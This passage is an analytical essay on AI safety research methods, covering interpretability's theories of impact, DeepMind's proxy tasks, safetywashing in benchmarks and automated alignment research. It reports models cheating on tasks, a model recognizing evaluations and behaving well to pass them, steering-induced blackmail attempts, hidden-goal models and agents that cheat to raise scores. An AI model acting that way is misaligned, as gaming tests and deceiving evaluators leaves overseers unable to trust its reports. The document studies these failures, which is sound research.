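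Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, criticized nearly every theory of impact on the list. He thought the field had no clear picture of what success would look like. After four refinements, researchers' explanation of a simple behavior in a tiny two-layer model still recovered only 86% of the model's performance. Segerie asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what they expected to achieve.

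Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, replied that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was. Segerie answered that this "proves too much", since people could defend almost any research that way. Segerie is right that appealing to unforeseeable benefits can't show which research to fund. But a theory's usefulness and its truth are separate questions. Newton could not have foreseen every use of his theory of gravity, but astronomers could check its predictions of where the planets would be. Researchers who can't say how their work will help can still say what it predicts about a model's behavior.

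Segerie's own claims were specific enough to be proved wrong, and he later wrote that some had become incorrect. One claim was that interpretability was nowhere near detecting deception. In 2025, a commenter said this was no longer true and cited an OpenAI study. In that study, a model that had learned to cheat on tasks scored 0% for misalignment on the main test, as did the original model. But a feature the researchers associated with a "toxic persona" was more active in the cheating model. The interpretability tools therefore detected a difference that the test missed, though this falls short of detecting deception.

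### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

By 2025, Nanda was running an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had lowered his hopes. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explained that it had shifted from trying to completely reverse engineer AI models to working on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a goal that nobody can test yet. For each task, the team asks whether success would make its members believe they had made progress toward the real goal. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly success would support that belief.

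The team had learned this from its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, and judged them mainly by how accurately they reproduced that activity with few features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much would be enough, or for what. The team learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built from these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. They mostly didn't, and the team made the method a lower priority.

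Its main example of a good proxy task comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The real goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and a current model that already behaves differently is a reasonable stand-in for them.

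But the 8% could be misleading. If the pattern also contained something related to misconduct, subtracting it might have caused the bad behavior instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened but considers it an important possibility to check. It also reports that subtracting several other patterns stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviors under study. If researchers try many patterns and emphasize the one that produces misconduct, the result is weaker evidence, just as one success is weaker evidence when there were ten possible signs. Researchers could guard against this by choosing the pattern before they look at misconduct.

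The simple method also did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, despite the years of work researchers had put into them. That fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, since the researchers used a broad pattern and only partly understood the model. A longtime skeptic who linked to their article called the DeepMind team's change of direction "entirely foreseeable".

The change only moderately supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. Suppose a leading team had an 80% chance of giving up on complete reverse engineering by the end of 2025 if the goal is out of reach, and a 40% chance if it is merely slow. The likelihood ratio is 2, so someone who was 50% confident that the goal is out of reach should now be 67% confident. The team had other reasons to change, including the possibility that very powerful AI is only two to five years away, which would make slow research less useful. It still regards ambitious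 reverse engineering as one bet among several, and finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

Results are easier to interpret when the task has a known answer. In one study that the team describes, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. The colleagues could clearly have failed, whereas Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI had no comparable check. But the colleagues had access to the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so a good search engine might have been enough to find the goal.

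The team also sets deadlines, which Lakatos never did. Its researchers may follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, but then must look for a task that shows their insight is real. If they can't find one, the team recommends moving on or extending the deadline once.

Ngo raised much the same objection to this approach as he had to Segerie. The team partly agrees and wants some of the field to keep doing research out of curiosity. But at minimum the team asks researchers only to predict that changing one thing in a model will have a particular effect, and Newton could have met that standard.

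Other critics worry about the proxies. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pursuing a metric will crowd out the pursuit of understanding. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the new approach but says the team never explains how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the real goal. The team does recommend looking for such failures. Its example is a lie detector that responds only when a model thinks "I should lie now", which would do very well on an easy benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically.

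### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Researchers compare models using standard tests called benchmarks, many of which are described as safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether models could do well on these safety benchmarks just by being more capable. They combined each model's scores on 12 tests of abilities such as math and reasoning into one capability score. They then ranked 26 chat models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

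| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science (used in research on supervising AI) | 77.7% |
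| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Higher scores mean safer behavior, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was 67.5%.

A developer could therefore train a larger model, do nothing new about safety, and report progress on TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The Millennium Villages Project made the same mistake early on, when it compared each site with its own past without accounting for the regional trend. Here, the trend to account for is the general growth in capability. The improvement may be real, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful. But safety researchers can't take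 credit for it unless scores rose by more than expected from the growth in capability.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. The Brier score, which Open Philanthropy used for its forecasts, had a 95.5% correlation with chat models' accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

The most capable models often come from companies that can also afford the most safety training, which might explain some of the high correlations. This is probably not the main explanation, because TruthfulQA also had a correlation of 69.7% among base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may have changed. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that gave models random scores would also have a low correlation.

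### What automated researchers leave unmeasured

One way to avoid safetywashing is to keep the model fixed and check that its capabilities stay about the same. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this with AI agents as the researchers. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on small models and used the results to improve their next attempt. They worked on ten failures that benchmarks can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

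The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten. The methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks matter because an agent that tries hundreds of ideas against one test will eventually find something that passes the test without fixing the problem.

For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favors the agents because it matches their best ideas, refined through repeated testing, against the average human idea. The humans might have done better with the same chance to test and revise. Still, Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve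 the agents' results.

The study is good evidence about failures that people already know how to measure, which is all its title claims. It can't show whether agents would find a failure that has no benchmark, or whether their methods would work on the largest models. It also can't rule out the problem Anthropic had with Sonnet 4.5, where a perfect score showed that the model had recognized the test.

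*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Agents built from the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may be little better evidence than one. *Automated Alignment Runs are Hard to Study* reports that agents at the research organization Arcadia Impact sometimes "brazenly cheat" when told to raise a score, and that the score often fails to capture what the task was meant to achieve. Human judgment can't easily solve these problems, since experts who compared safety proposals agreed barely more often than chance before they discussed them. Researchers could test the agents more severely by planting a failure in a model, not telling the agents what it was, and asking them whether the model was safe to release.

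Most published safety research also relies on automated scoring. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found, 93.8% rely on automated metrics and 0.8%, or about 17 papers, draw on evidence from deployed systems. Silva and Oduro argue that the field neglects harm to Black people, and they state what would count against their view. For example, their claim about the field's methods would have been wrong if safety papers had used evidence from deployed systems, audits or human participants about as often as AI ethics papers do.

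The count probably misses some evidence, because the language models processed only titles and abstracts, and companies often use venues other than conferences to publish what they learn from their own systems. Research on dangers that don't exist yet can't draw on deployed systems. But with so few papers using evidence from deployed systems, researchers in the field will be slow to notice when their benchmarks stop matching how models behave in practice.

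Silva and Oduro also found that the share of accepted papers on safety grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. This growth is consistent with Hendrycks and Woodside's hope that clear problems and metrics would draw mainstream researchers into the field. But it is weak evidence that field-building caused the growth, because the success of ChatGPT and its rivals would have attracted many of the same people. The evidence would be stronger if safety topics with ready-made benchmarks and prizes had grown faster than similar topics without them.
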